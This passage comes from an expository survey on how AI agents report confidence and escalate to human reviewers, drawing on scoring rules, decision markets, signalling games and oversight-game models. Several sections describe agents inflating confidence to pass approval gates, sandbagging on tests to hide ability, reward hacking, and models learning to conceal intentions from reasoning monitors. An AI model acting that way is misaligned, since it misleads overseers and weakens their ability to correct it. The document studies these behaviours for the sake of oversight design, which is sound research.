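Suppose an agent is right on 95% of cases in one half of its caseload and 85% in the other, but reports 90% confidence for all of them. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it passes a standard calibration check. But a gate that stops cases below 90% confidence would let every case through, including the 85% half that it should stop.

Lovén and colleagues call this pooling, and they define calibration case by case because of it. The usual definition compares averages, and under it the impossibility no longer holds, because a pooled report can satisfy all three requirements while giving the operator no information about the case at hand. The Brier score penalises pooling, but in this example by only 0.05² = 0.0025 per case. An operator can check for pooling by running the agent many times on the same task and comparing its success rate with its reports.

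Small inflation takes a lot of data to detect, even without pooling. The random error in an observed success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so detecting an inflation of size d takes on the order of 1/d² cases. By the bound Lovén and colleagues use, about 150 cases are enough to detect an inflation of 20 percentage points with at most a 5% chance of error either way. For 5 points the figure is about 2,400, and for 2 points about 15,000. Reports of 100% confidence are easier to refute, because a single failure is enough.

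The operator must also know the outcomes of these cases. A company that sees a few dozen risky rewrites a year could catch gross exaggeration of confidence, but not the modest exaggeration that gets borderline cases through a gate.

### Testing the inflation condition

To test these predictions, Lovén and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. The model produced up to 32 answers to each task, and a program chose the one with the highest combined score for accuracy and passing the gate. The researchers tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the autonomy weight, the gate and the random seed. They calculated each answer's confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Asking the model directly had not worked in an earlier run, where it claimed 100% confidence in 93% of the selected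 answers and 95% confidence in the rest.

With no reward for passing the gate, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty. With the same number of answers and the highest autonomy weight, the penalty was 41% greater than with no such reward. Reports also clustered just above the gate, as the theory predicts. On tasks where the model's true success rate was below a 70% gate, 66% of the chosen reports were no more than ten points above the gate, compared with 19% without selection. Choosing answers at random removed the effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, and all five of their main predictions held again.

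The large number of configurations makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The program knew the right answers and applied the scoring formula directly, so the experiment confirms that the formula favours inflated reports. The researchers trained no model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to inflate its reports. They also revised two of their five tests after fixing the original plan.

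Whether training leads the agent to the inflated report depends on how much its reports vary. If they vary only slightly, training may not change a truthful agent, because a 90% gate blocks a report of 71% just as it blocks one of 70%. If some reports happen to pass the gate, training will reinforce them. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, described earlier, most of the trained models learned to call buggy programs correct when doing so earned a clearly higher reward.

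### When the report decides what anyone observes

The Brier score requires an outcome, and a blocked proposal may never have one. If the chief executive rejects the login rewrite, nobody learns whether it would have worked. The operator must then decide how to treat the unscored report, and simple rules give the agent a reason to misreport its confidence. If unscored reports count as zero, the agent can avoid every penalty by always reporting low confidence. If the operator adds 1 to each Brier score so that it is never negative, the agent gains by being scored. An agent with a true confidence of 70% then averages 0.75 by claiming 90% and passing the gate, but gets zero if it reports 70% and is blocked.

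Economists and computer scientists found this problem in decision markets, where experts forecast the result of each option and the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast is that solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind has a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses.

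If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and pays nothing, because the expert didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has made the worse investment.

Othman and Sandholm first described this flaw in 2010. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), they proved that no symmetric scoring rule (roughly, one that treats the options alike) fully corrects it when the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed that strictly truthful forecasts require the decision maker to take every option with some probability, including those that look bad.

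*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes how to score the agent under this arrangement. The operator divides the score by the probability with which the option taken was chosen. For example, a company that runs a random 5% of blocked proposals multiplies their scores by 20. On average, the agent's score then doesn't depend on whether the gate blocks its proposal.

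The company must sometimes act against its own judgment. In the login example, acting at a true confidence of 60% loses $60 more than a review, so running 5% of such rewrites costs an average of $3 per blocked rewrite. If a mistake costs $10,000, this rises to $195. A cheaper option is to run blocked rewrites in a test copy of the system under simulated heavy use, where the race condition would show up without affecting customers.

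Asking for a recommendation avoids the need for random choices. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that a decision maker who wants the highest expected value can pay a single expert in a way that makes recommending the best option the expert's best choice. The expert has to share in the result of that option. But the decision maker learns less this way. According to Lovén and colleagues' summary of a 2020 result by Oesterheld and Conitzer, when reports drive the decision, a reward can reliably draw out only the expected value of the recommended option. An agent can therefore have good reason to recommend escalation honestly, but not to report accurately how the rewrite would have gone.

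*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has two or more forecasters compete for a fixed total score, so one gains only what the others lose. If one exaggerates an option's prospects, another can raise its own score by reporting the true figure. In equilibrium, the decision maker picks the best option without randomising. Competition gives little protection if the forecasters are copies of one model with the same mistaken beliefs.

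### Which remedy fits an AI agent

None of these scoring methods removes the agent's bonus for acting alone. Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to deal with it, which they call commitment and role separation.

Under commitment, the operator decides in advance which kinds of action the agent may take and has a trusted person or system handle everything else, including cases where the agent's confidence is below the threshold. The model assumes truthful reporting, because it assumes that some mechanism blocks any departure from the agreed policy. An operator who can't see the agent's true confidence can't enforce the threshold. A list of permitted kinds of action is much easier to enforce. For example, a rule that every change to login code goes to a reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, though it will also send the reviewer some harmless changes.

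Role separation assigns the report to a second model, a critic, which is rewarded only by the Brier score and so gains nothing when the gate approves. The critic resembles the triage-only agent, except that it states a probability and leaves the routing to the gate. It must know as much about the proposal's chances as the agent that made it, and its score understates the effect of small errors. If its estimates are typically off by a small amount σ, the Brier penalty grows with σ², but the share of cases on the wrong side of the gate grows with σ. Separation also doesn't correct honest overconfidence. The second copies in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment had no stake in approval but still greatly overestimated the success rate.

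*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows how a weaker monitor's own bias affects which agents it approves. In the model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1 that only the agent can see. The monitor knows the size of the agent's bias and can either approve the agent or impose a default of one half. An unbiased monitor approves agents with a bias of up to about 0.29, since the default is often wrong too. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 in the same direction as the agent's approves agents with a bias of up to about 0.41. An agent with a bias of 0.41 causes the human about twice the expected loss of the default.

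In Lovén and colleagues' result, the reward for acting is fixed, and the designer chooses only a gate and a scoring rule. A designer who sets the agent's whole reward has a more direct solution, which is to ensure that the agent doesn't gain by acting alone when it is likely to be wrong.

Suppose the agent loses 400 points for a wrong action and 100 for an escalation, matching the costs in the login example, and the gate is at 75%. If its true confidence is 70%, overstating it to pass the gate and act would lose 120 points on average, so the agent does better to report truthfully and escalate. At 80%, acting loses only 80 points on average, and a truthful report passes the gate. The agent has no reason to lie in either case, and the Brier score gives it a further reason to be truthful.

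The penalties must match the gate, so an operator who raises the gate out of caution should also raise the penalty for errors. If the operator raises the gate to 90% but leaves the penalties alone, an agent that is 80% confident gains 20 points by claiming 90%. The Brier term would need a weight of at least 2,000 to prevent that, because the false claim lowers the agent's expected score by only 0.1² = 0.01 times the weight.

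The designer can also compensate the agent for the bonus it forgoes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts who care which decision follows from their forecast. The basic idea is to compensate them whenever a truthful forecast leads to a decision they like less. This requires knowing how strongly they prefer one decision to another. That is hard to find out for a human expert, but the designer of an AI agent can calculate it from the agent's reward function if the agent's behaviour really follows that function.

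Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer is unsure of the agent's preferences, which training produces in ways that nobody fully understands. They also point out that a reward can depend only on what the evaluator can measure. An evaluator who sees outcomes but not actions can learn what the agent believes, but not what it prefers or is able to do. An evaluator who can measure both exactly can set a reward for every action in every situation and obtain the best result. Operators of coding agents fall between these cases, because they can log every action but learn of some faults only much later.

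Tying an agent's reward to the consequences of its decisions thus suits a developer that trains the agent and can trace its errors. A company that buys a finished agent can't change its reward, so a list of mandatory reviews and a separate critic would serve it better. The company could also widen the agent's permissions if its reports have proved accurate. Tian (2026) models future permissions as such an incentive in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*. But wider permissions also reward the agent for acting alone, so granting them merely for confident reports would bring back the original problem.

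### Charging a fee for each escalation

A simpler scheme does not require confidence reports. The agent decides for itself whether to escalate, and pays a fee k for each escalation and a penalty L for each error. Its best threshold is therefore 1 − k/L, as in the earlier cost rule. In the login example, L is $400, and a fee of $100 gives the right threshold of 75%. A fee of $20 would make the agent escalate whenever its confidence was below 95%. At $300 it would escalate only when its confidence was below 25%, and at $400 or more it would never escalate.

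When some errors go undetected, the operator can lower the fee instead of raising the penalty. If the operator detects only half of all errors, a fee of $50 restores the 75% threshold.

The operator could also charge only for needless escalations, where the agent's proposal turns out to have been right. An agent that escalates then pays the fee k with probability p, so it should escalate when p is below L / (L + k). A fee of about $133 gives the 75% threshold. The agent pays nothing for a justified escalation, but someone again has to find out whether the blocked proposal would have worked.

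Fees also affect the companies that run agents. In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) considers an insurer that charges a toll for each risky action an agent takes. If the agent issues an invalid command, the software rejects it before the insurer can price it. A contract that counts this as a safe outcome can reward a company for using an unreliable model. In Chen's larger test, one model, Kimi K2.5, produced invalid commands about 36% of the time.

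Suppose the toll averages $12, a completed action is worth $5 to the company, and a failed one costs it $2 in delays. The company then loses $7 when an action is completed but only $2 when it fails, so each failure saves it $5. Chen proposes sending every malformed command to a person and charging the company a fee. A $5 fee would cancel the saving, and a fee equal to the toll would cancel it even if the insurer didn't know the company's other figures.

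This sets a minimum fee, and the threshold formula sets a maximum, above which the agent fails to escalate cases it should. The two can conflict if the contract charges the same fee for malformed commands and deliberate requests for review, and the company passes that fee on to the agent. Separate fees avoid this, because a high fee for malformed commands then doesn't discourage honest requests.

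Over-escalation may be harder to expose than under-escalation. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. An agent that keeps a task beyond its ability will eventually fail at it, but one that hands over a task it could have done can claim that it wasn't able to, and may deliberately do badly on a test to hide its ability. Operators should therefore be wary of giving easier terms to agents that test poorly. In their related model, the operator caps how far an agent may go. The cap must never fall as demonstrated ability rises, or capable agents will gain by underperforming.

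### Giving credit for not answering

Most tests of language models effectively penalize declining to answer as much as answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, saying "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, one gave partial credit for "I don't know" and the other nine gave none, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults.

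They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the scoring used in the exam experiments, with the penalty calculated from t, so a wrong answer loses 3 points when t is 75% and 9 points when t is 90%. Stating the level matters because different applications need different levels, and the model has no other way to determine which one applies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue again, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that tests should disclose how they penalise errors.

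The same arithmetic applies to an agent that can escalate. A test that can't deduct points could give 0.75 points for an escalation, 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one, which again makes 75% confidence the threshold for acting. Developers would then have less reason to prefer a version of the agent that guesses.

Training can make calibration worse as well as better. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Bergemann and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues that tried to reward truthfulness directly, by scoring models' answers on how well they predicted other models' answers. This method doesn't require a known outcome. Training on those scores recovered most of the accuracy that the models had lost when the researchers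 trained them to deceive.

In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a second model criticised the agent's work before a judge model assigned the training reward. This reduced reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend. But Baker and colleagues (2025) found that training a model against a monitor that read its written reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions while it kept exploiting the task. A critic whose output is used to train the agent may therefore become less reliable over time, even if the critic has no incentive to report falsely.

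## Whether the reviewer believes a request for review

An honest request for review achieves nothing if the reviewer approves the action anyway. Tong shows that this can happen even when the agent and the reviewer want exactly the same outcome.

### A robot that gains nothing by asking

Tong's main example is the warehouse robot described earlier, whose fast grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if the bracket is giving way. Only the robot knows which is true. The reviewer is a floor supervisor who puts the chance of a hazard at 30%.

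The robot can act or ask. If it asks, the supervisor can allow the grab or stop it. Tong takes these moves from *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the human can't override an agent that acts without asking, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. Stopping the grab is worth 0, asking subtracts 100 from the payoff, and the robot and the supervisor share all gains and losses.

Suppose the supervisor doesn't treat a request as evidence about the shelf. She expects the grab to be worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so she would approve it even if the robot asked. The robot can predict that asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it goes ahead without asking, even though it knows the grab will probably topple the stack.

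Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The supervisor can then infer from a request that the grab is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know her priorities, however, and sees a 50% chance that she would accept the grab even on a faulty shelf. A request about a faulty shelf therefore saves 0.5 × 840 = 420 on average, and subtracting 100 for the request leaves 320. Since 30% of grabs are hazardous, this understanding is worth 0.30 × 320 = 96 per proposed grab compared with never asking.

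### The region of avoidable harm

Two thresholds separate these outcomes. The first, b\*, concerns the robot's uncertainty about the supervisor. If b is the probability that she would want to stop a hazardous grab, a request that she believes saves 840b on average and costs 100. It is worthwhile when

b > b\* = 100 / 840 ≈ 0.12.

The second threshold, q\*, concerns the supervisor's uncertainty about the shelf. If q is her estimate of the chance of a hazard and she ignores what the request implies, she stops the grab only when 430(1 − q) − 840q is negative, which means

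q > q\* = 430 / 1270 ≈ 0.34.

Avoidable harm occurs when b is above 0.12 and q is at or below 0.34. In this region, the robot knows of the danger and stopping would help on average, but the supervisor approves because of her prior belief. The warehouse is just inside this region, at q = 0.30.

A generally safe robot is therefore more likely to have its warnings ignored. If the hazard rate rose slightly, to 35%, the same supervisor would stop the grab whenever the robot asked, so the robot would ask about every faulty shelf. For a supervisor who cares about the hazard, the average result would rise from 49 to about 245, even though hazards would be more common.

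When the supervisor believes the requests, q no longer affects whether the robot should ask, only how often the rule is useful. Tong concludes that q\* results from communication that isn't credible, not from the decision problem itself.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it commits nobody to anything and nobody can check it. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains that cheap talk can always fail completely, even between people with identical interests. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to choose messages carefully, and if the sender chooses them carelessly, the receiver is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

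The robot's request costs 100, so it isn't quite cheap talk and should be easier to believe. Only a robot that knows of a hazard could gain by asking, because a robot with a sound shelf would at best get approval it didn't need. A supervisor who followed this reasoning, which Sobel calls the intuitive criterion, would take even an unexpected request as a warning.

The failure Tong describes therefore requires a supervisor who doesn't reason this way or has grounds not to. Tong suggests that the supervisor may not know the robot's rule, may not find it credible, or may use an interface that doesn't present the request as a warning. Real agents also request review for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a company policy requiring a person to approve every payment. A chief executive who receives both kinds of request in the same format can't infer a race condition from the coding agent's request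 alone.

### Learning from accidents and from requests

A supervisor who ignores requests can still learn from what happens. Tong has the robot and the supervisor face the same shelf repeatedly. Each bad result raises the supervisor's estimate of the hazard, and once that estimate passes 34%, she will stop the grab when the robot asks.

In the warehouse, one grab is enough. On a faulty shelf, 90% of grabs topple the stack or drop the item, which never happens on a sound shelf. The other 10% look normal but are followed by instability. That result is twice as likely on a faulty shelf as on a sound one, so it still raises her estimate that the shelf is faulty from 30% to 46%. Learning this way costs an average of 840.

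Subtler faults take longer to notice. Tong proves that the average number of rounds is at least L/η, where L is the gap between the supervisor's starting estimate and the threshold, measured in log-odds, and η is the average evidence from one result when the fault is present. Suppose a fault raises the chance of a costly failure from 5% to 10% per run, with the same starting estimate and threshold. Then L is about 0.18 and η about 0.021, so the supervisor needs at least nine runs on average. Tong's upper limit is 42.

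The robot can also ask every time it knows of a hazard, even though the supervisor will ignore the first request. In Tong's model, she then infers that only a robot that knew of a hazard would have asked, and she stops the grab from the next round on. The robot loses 100 once, on a request that has no immediate effect but makes later ones effective. If b exceeds b\*/γ, where γ is the weight of the next round's result relative to this one's, this is better than never asking. If γ is 0.9, the threshold rises only from 0.12 to 0.13.

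Tong leaves open which approach is better in general. In the warehouse, the early request is wasted because the first accident is enough to change the supervisor's mind. With the subtler fault, a request could replace many rounds of losses. But the delay comes from Tong's assumption about how the supervisor responds. If she drew the same conclusion when the first request arrived, there would be no losses to replace.

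Both methods also depend on the hazard staying the same. If a coding agent finds a different fault each week, the chief executive has little chance to learn about any one of them. The chief executive can still learn whether the agent's requests are usually justified, and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists a reliable record as one thing that can make cheap talk credible.

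### Requests have to be selective

A request is a warning only if the agent makes it more often in dangerous cases than in safe ones. Suppose the robot asks about every faulty shelf and also about a share x of the sound ones. After a request, the chance of a hazard is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70x).

If the robot asks about every shelf, the chance that a shelf it asks about is unsound is still 30%, so the supervisor approves every grab and each request wastes 100. If it asks about half of the sound shelves, the chance is 46% and she stops the grab after each request, which also prevents many safe grabs. The net gain is then 96 − 220.5x, where x is the share of sound shelves the robot asks about, and it falls to zero when x is about 44%. Between 44% and 84%, the supervisor is right to stop the grab after a request, but the two would do better if the robot never asked. Above 84%, she ignores requests.

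When hazards are rare, the robot must be much more selective about requesting review. If only 5% of shelves were faulty, the supervisor would ignore requests once the robot asked about more than roughly 10% of the sound shelves. The arrangement would already be losing money when the robot asked about just over 5% of them.

Many permission systems can't meet this standard because they require approval for whole types of action. A prompt that appears every time an agent wants to run a certain command doesn't show whether the agent has found a problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users are right to approve those, so the figure doesn't prove that they ignore warnings.

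Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, based on the same company's data. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the form of a request matters.

An operator could give the agent a separate kind of request, only for cases where it has found a specific danger, and display these requests differently from routine prompts. The agent would need a reason not to overuse them, such as a fee or a scored confidence report. Fewer requests would reduce the reviewer's fatigue, and each one would be more informative even to a reviewer who never tires.

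### When the human knows the answer

Earlier work made deferring to a human look much easier. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, which the human knows but the robot is unsure about.

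If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. For example, if a grab is worth +430 with probability 0.70 and −840 with probability 0.30, acting at once is worth 49 on average. If the human knows which kind of grab it is, waiting is worth 0.70 × 430 = 301, because the human allows only the good grabs.

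The result depends on the human's choice being informative. A human who switched the robot off at random half the time would reduce the value of waiting to half of 49. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

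Tong's robot also fails to ask for review, but for a different reason. It already knows about the shelf, and the supervisor has to infer from the request what the robot knows.

### When not asking serves the human

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the agent can each know something the other doesn't. The agent can always wait for the human without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything the human knows. When each has information the other lacks, the best policy can be to wait in some cases and act alone in others, even if the human is perfectly rational.

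In their first example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

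If the agent always waits, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a human with version 2.0 approves. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The agent does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. It occasionally runs legacy code on the wrong version, but that loses only 1, and it gains the 3 that a human with version 1.0 would have refused. If the agent could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait and the average would be 2.

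It might seem that any communication would bring the agent closer to always waiting. Another of their examples shows that a little can have the opposite effect. The agent sees one of three kinds of case. Kinds A and B are rare and matter a great deal, while kind C is common and matters little. The human sees one of four equally likely situations. With A and B each making up 5% of cases, carrying out the action is worth:

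| Human's situation | Kind A (5%) | Kind B (5%) | Kind C (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100 | −200 | −1.1 |
| 2 | −200 | +100 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −200 | −200 | +1.1 |
| 4 | +200 | +200 | +11.1 |

Without any messages, the agent should always wait. The human can't tell the kinds apart and approves only in situation 4, for an average of 7.5. If the agent has two words, it does best to use them to distinguish A from B, because confusing them can lose 200. That leaves no word for C, so the agent acts alone on C, where mistakes lose little. The average rises to 9.75, but the agent now waits in only 10% of cases. With a third word, it can name every kind and always waits again, for an average of 10.25.

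With exactly these payoffs, the agent could also reach 9.75 by always waiting and using the same word for B and C. Reducing the two small losses in the last column by a quarter breaks the tie in favour of acting alone, so the conclusion holds with that minor change.

Giving the human more information can also make the best agent wait less often. In a variant of the file example, if the human sees only whether the version starts with 1 or 2, the agent should always wait. If the human sees the full version number, the agent should run one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

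A falling escalation rate therefore shows neither that an agent has begun to avoid oversight nor that all is well. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in such a model may omit things people care about, so an agent that maximises it by acting alone could still do harm. They assume that human feedback is free and that the agent and the human interact only once.

They then consider a human who, like Tong's supervisor, draws no conclusion from being asked. Experiments suggest that people often reason only one or two steps about what others know. With such a human, the agent can still do best by acting alone, and giving the human more information can make the result worse.

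### When the agent wants something else

Tong's solution can still work despite some conflict of interest. Suppose the robot also earns a private bonus for every grab it carries out, and the supervisor believes its requests. Asking about a faulty shelf gains the robot 320 from the shared payoff but carries a 50% chance of losing the bonus, so it still asks as long as the bonus is below 640. If the bonus is for asking instead, the robot avoids asking about sound shelves only while the bonus is below 315, the average loss from a false alarm. Above that, it asks about every shelf, so its requests carry no information.

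Conflict also limits how detailed a message can be. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender whose preferred action always differs somewhat from the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the best available ranges become coarser as the conflict grows. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof and confirms the theorem.

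Suppose a software change needs between 0 and 15 hours of testing, every amount is equally likely, and only the agent knows the figure. The reviewer wants to order exactly the right amount, while the agent always prefers 45 minutes less. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount ordered and the amount it prefers. If the reviewer believed exact figures, the agent would understate each one by 45 minutes. In the most informative arrangement, the agent reports only whether the change needs under 8 hours, 8 to 13 hours, or over 13 hours, and the reviewer orders the middle of that range, which is 4, 10.5 or 14 hours.

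These messages can be honest because a false one would move the reviewer's choice too far. When a change needs 9 hours of testing, the agent would like 8.25. An honest message leads the reviewer to choose 10.5 hours, which is closer to 8.25 than the 4 hours the reviewer would choose after a false message. The ranges are narrower at the top because an agent that wants less testing is more believable when it admits that a change needs a lot. If the conflict shrinks to six minutes, nine messages are possible. If it reaches 3 hours and 45 minutes, the agent can't convey anything.

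Even a small conflict of interest makes an agent's reports uninformative if the agent wants the same response whatever it has found. An agent rewarded only for completed changes always wants approval, so the reviewer learns nothing from its assurance that a change is safe. The reviewer would believe a request for review from such an agent, but the agent has no reason to make one.

A reviewer may be able to trust how an agent ranks its cases even when the agent's rating of each case isn't credible. Sobel describes Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result that a biased sender can honestly report which of several similar items is largest, but not how large any of them is. If an agent wants more review than the company does for every change, its claim that each one is urgent is worthless, but its choice of which to review first may be reliable.

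Experiments broadly support the theory that people convey less information when their interests diverge (*Truthful AI Advisors*, 2026), and Condorelli and Furlan (2024) found the same tendency in simulated agents trained by reinforcement learning. But human receivers often respond differently than the theory predicts. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* cites some studies in which they trusted biased messages too much and others in which they discounted useful information too heavily. A reviewer's independent knowledge can also make the sender's messages less informative, as Moreno de Barreda (2010) shows in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*.

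A reviewer who can check an agent's evidence has less need to trust the agent. *Verification Required* (2026) explains that when evidence is easy to provide and verify, silence becomes suspicious and senders gradually reveal the truth. An agent that has found the race condition can attach a test that triggers it, so the chief executive could reasonably doubt a warning without one. Silence is harder to interpret, because an agent hiding a fault looks the same as one that found nothing.

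The reviewer's own goals can also differ from the company's. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) models a truthful AI adviser and a decision maker who wants to look better than the AI or share the blame with it. Suppose the correct answer is "no" in 60% of cases and the decision maker's own judgement is right 80% of the time. The decision maker gains 1 for being right, loses 1 for being wrong together with the AI and loses 3 for being wrong alone.

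By their formulas, if the AI is slightly less than 75% accurate, the decision maker weighs the AI's opinion and their own, and is right about 81% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, the decision maker copies it and is right only about 75% of the time. Just above that point, if the AI answers "yes" and the decision maker's own judgement is "no", they think the AI is probably wrong, by odds of almost two to one, but agree with it to avoid being wrong alone.

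## The reviewer's effort, judgement and limited time

A reviewer who believes a request still has to decide the case correctly, and soon enough for the decision to matter. The escalation threshold represents the reviewer with two numbers, the cost of a review (c_l) and the chance that the reviewer errs (h). Both depend on which cases the agent sends, what it writes about them, how the company pays the reviewer and how many other cases are waiting.

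### The reviewer's queue is not a random sample

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 proposed changes contain a serious fault. The agent escalates 40 of the faulty changes and 95 of the 950 sound ones. The reviewer then receives 135 changes, of which about 30% are faulty, compared with 5% of all changes. About 1% of the 865 changes that the agent does not escalate are faulty.

A reviewer who assumes the company-wide fault rate of 5% will misread the evidence about an escalated change. Suppose a quick check raises an alarm on 60% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. After an alarm, the chance of a fault is 24% for a change picked at random but 72% for an escalated one. A reviewer who uses the company-wide rate will therefore dismiss an alarm that is probably right.

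Selection also makes the reviewer's average accuracy a poor guide to their accuracy on escalated changes. A reviewer who catches 60% of faults and passes 99% of sound changes would judge 97% of all 1,000 changes correctly, but only 87% of the escalated ones, because faults are more common among them. The escalated changes are probably harder too, since the agent sends the ones it can't settle. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the faults among them and passes 90% of the sound changes, accuracy falls to 75%. The threshold formula should therefore use an h of about 25%, not 3%. With the costs from the login example, this lowers the right threshold from 72% to about 50%.

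Reviewers can learn little from the queue about what the agent missed. An agent that escalated only 20 of the faulty changes and 47 of the sound ones would also produce a queue with 30% faults, but it would miss 30 faulty changes instead of 10. To tell the two agents apart, someone has to examine a sample of the changes they did not escalate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The reviewer usually has some information of their own and has to combine it with the agent's report. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each recognise 70% of ill patients and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy ones. If only one result is available and it is positive, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill, but if both are positive, the chance is 83.1%.

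The second figure is right only if the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently. If both read the same X-ray and always react to it the same way, the second positive result adds nothing, and the chance is still 6.5%. Someone who still treats the two results as separate evidence is making a mistake that economists call correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues prove that, for common measures of error, the benefit of giving a person AI advice equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for using it badly. To find out when the penalty is larger, they model a person and an AI that both estimate an unknown number. Each has some evidence, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand,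 τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, then a person who ignores the overlap has an average squared error of

1/T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error that the person would make if the evidence were separate. The second is the extra error caused by the overlap. The table shows the results of the formulas when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is two-thirds. With these values, the person's average squared error without any advice is 0.500.

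| Strength of the AI's evidence (τ_A) | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

A person who allows for the overlap always gains from the AI's advice, but one who ignores it does slightly worse with advice from the weakest AI than with none. When τ_A is between 0.67 and 1.11, even the person who ignores the overlap does better with the AI than either does alone. Above 1.11, the company would do better to use the AI's answer directly.

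The mistake does less harm when there is less overlap. If the person already knows less than half of the AI's evidence, any advice helps. With these numbers, once the overlap exceeds three-quarters, an assisted person who ignores the overlap is never the best choice, however good the AI is.

The chief executive who knows the company's priorities but not its code starts with little knowledge that overlaps with the agent's. The overlap grows if the chief executive judges the rewrite from the agent's summary and then counts the agent's recommendation as a second opinion. The two opinions will often agree, but only because both rest on the same summary. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from what the person already has. A request for review could, for instance, mark which findings come from documents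 the reviewer has seen.

The model is useful mainly for identifying the danger. It describes a person who knows exactly how reliable the AI is but completely overlooks the overlap, and the researchers leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future work. They also conclude that a good enough AI will eventually do better alone, but this depends on people never learning to use its advice.

### Advice that stops the reviewer from looking further

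A reviewer can also respond to a report by investigating less. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a rational person who is given AI advice and then decides how much effort to put into gathering more information. They ask whether the advice makes the final decision better or worse, without counting the person's effort.

They prove that advice never makes the decision worse on average when there are only two possible states, such as "the change is faulty" and "the change is sound", but it can when there are three. In their example, 10% of patients have a severe illness and gain 3 units from treatment, 30% have a mild illness and gain 1, and 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3. Withholding treatment is worth 0.

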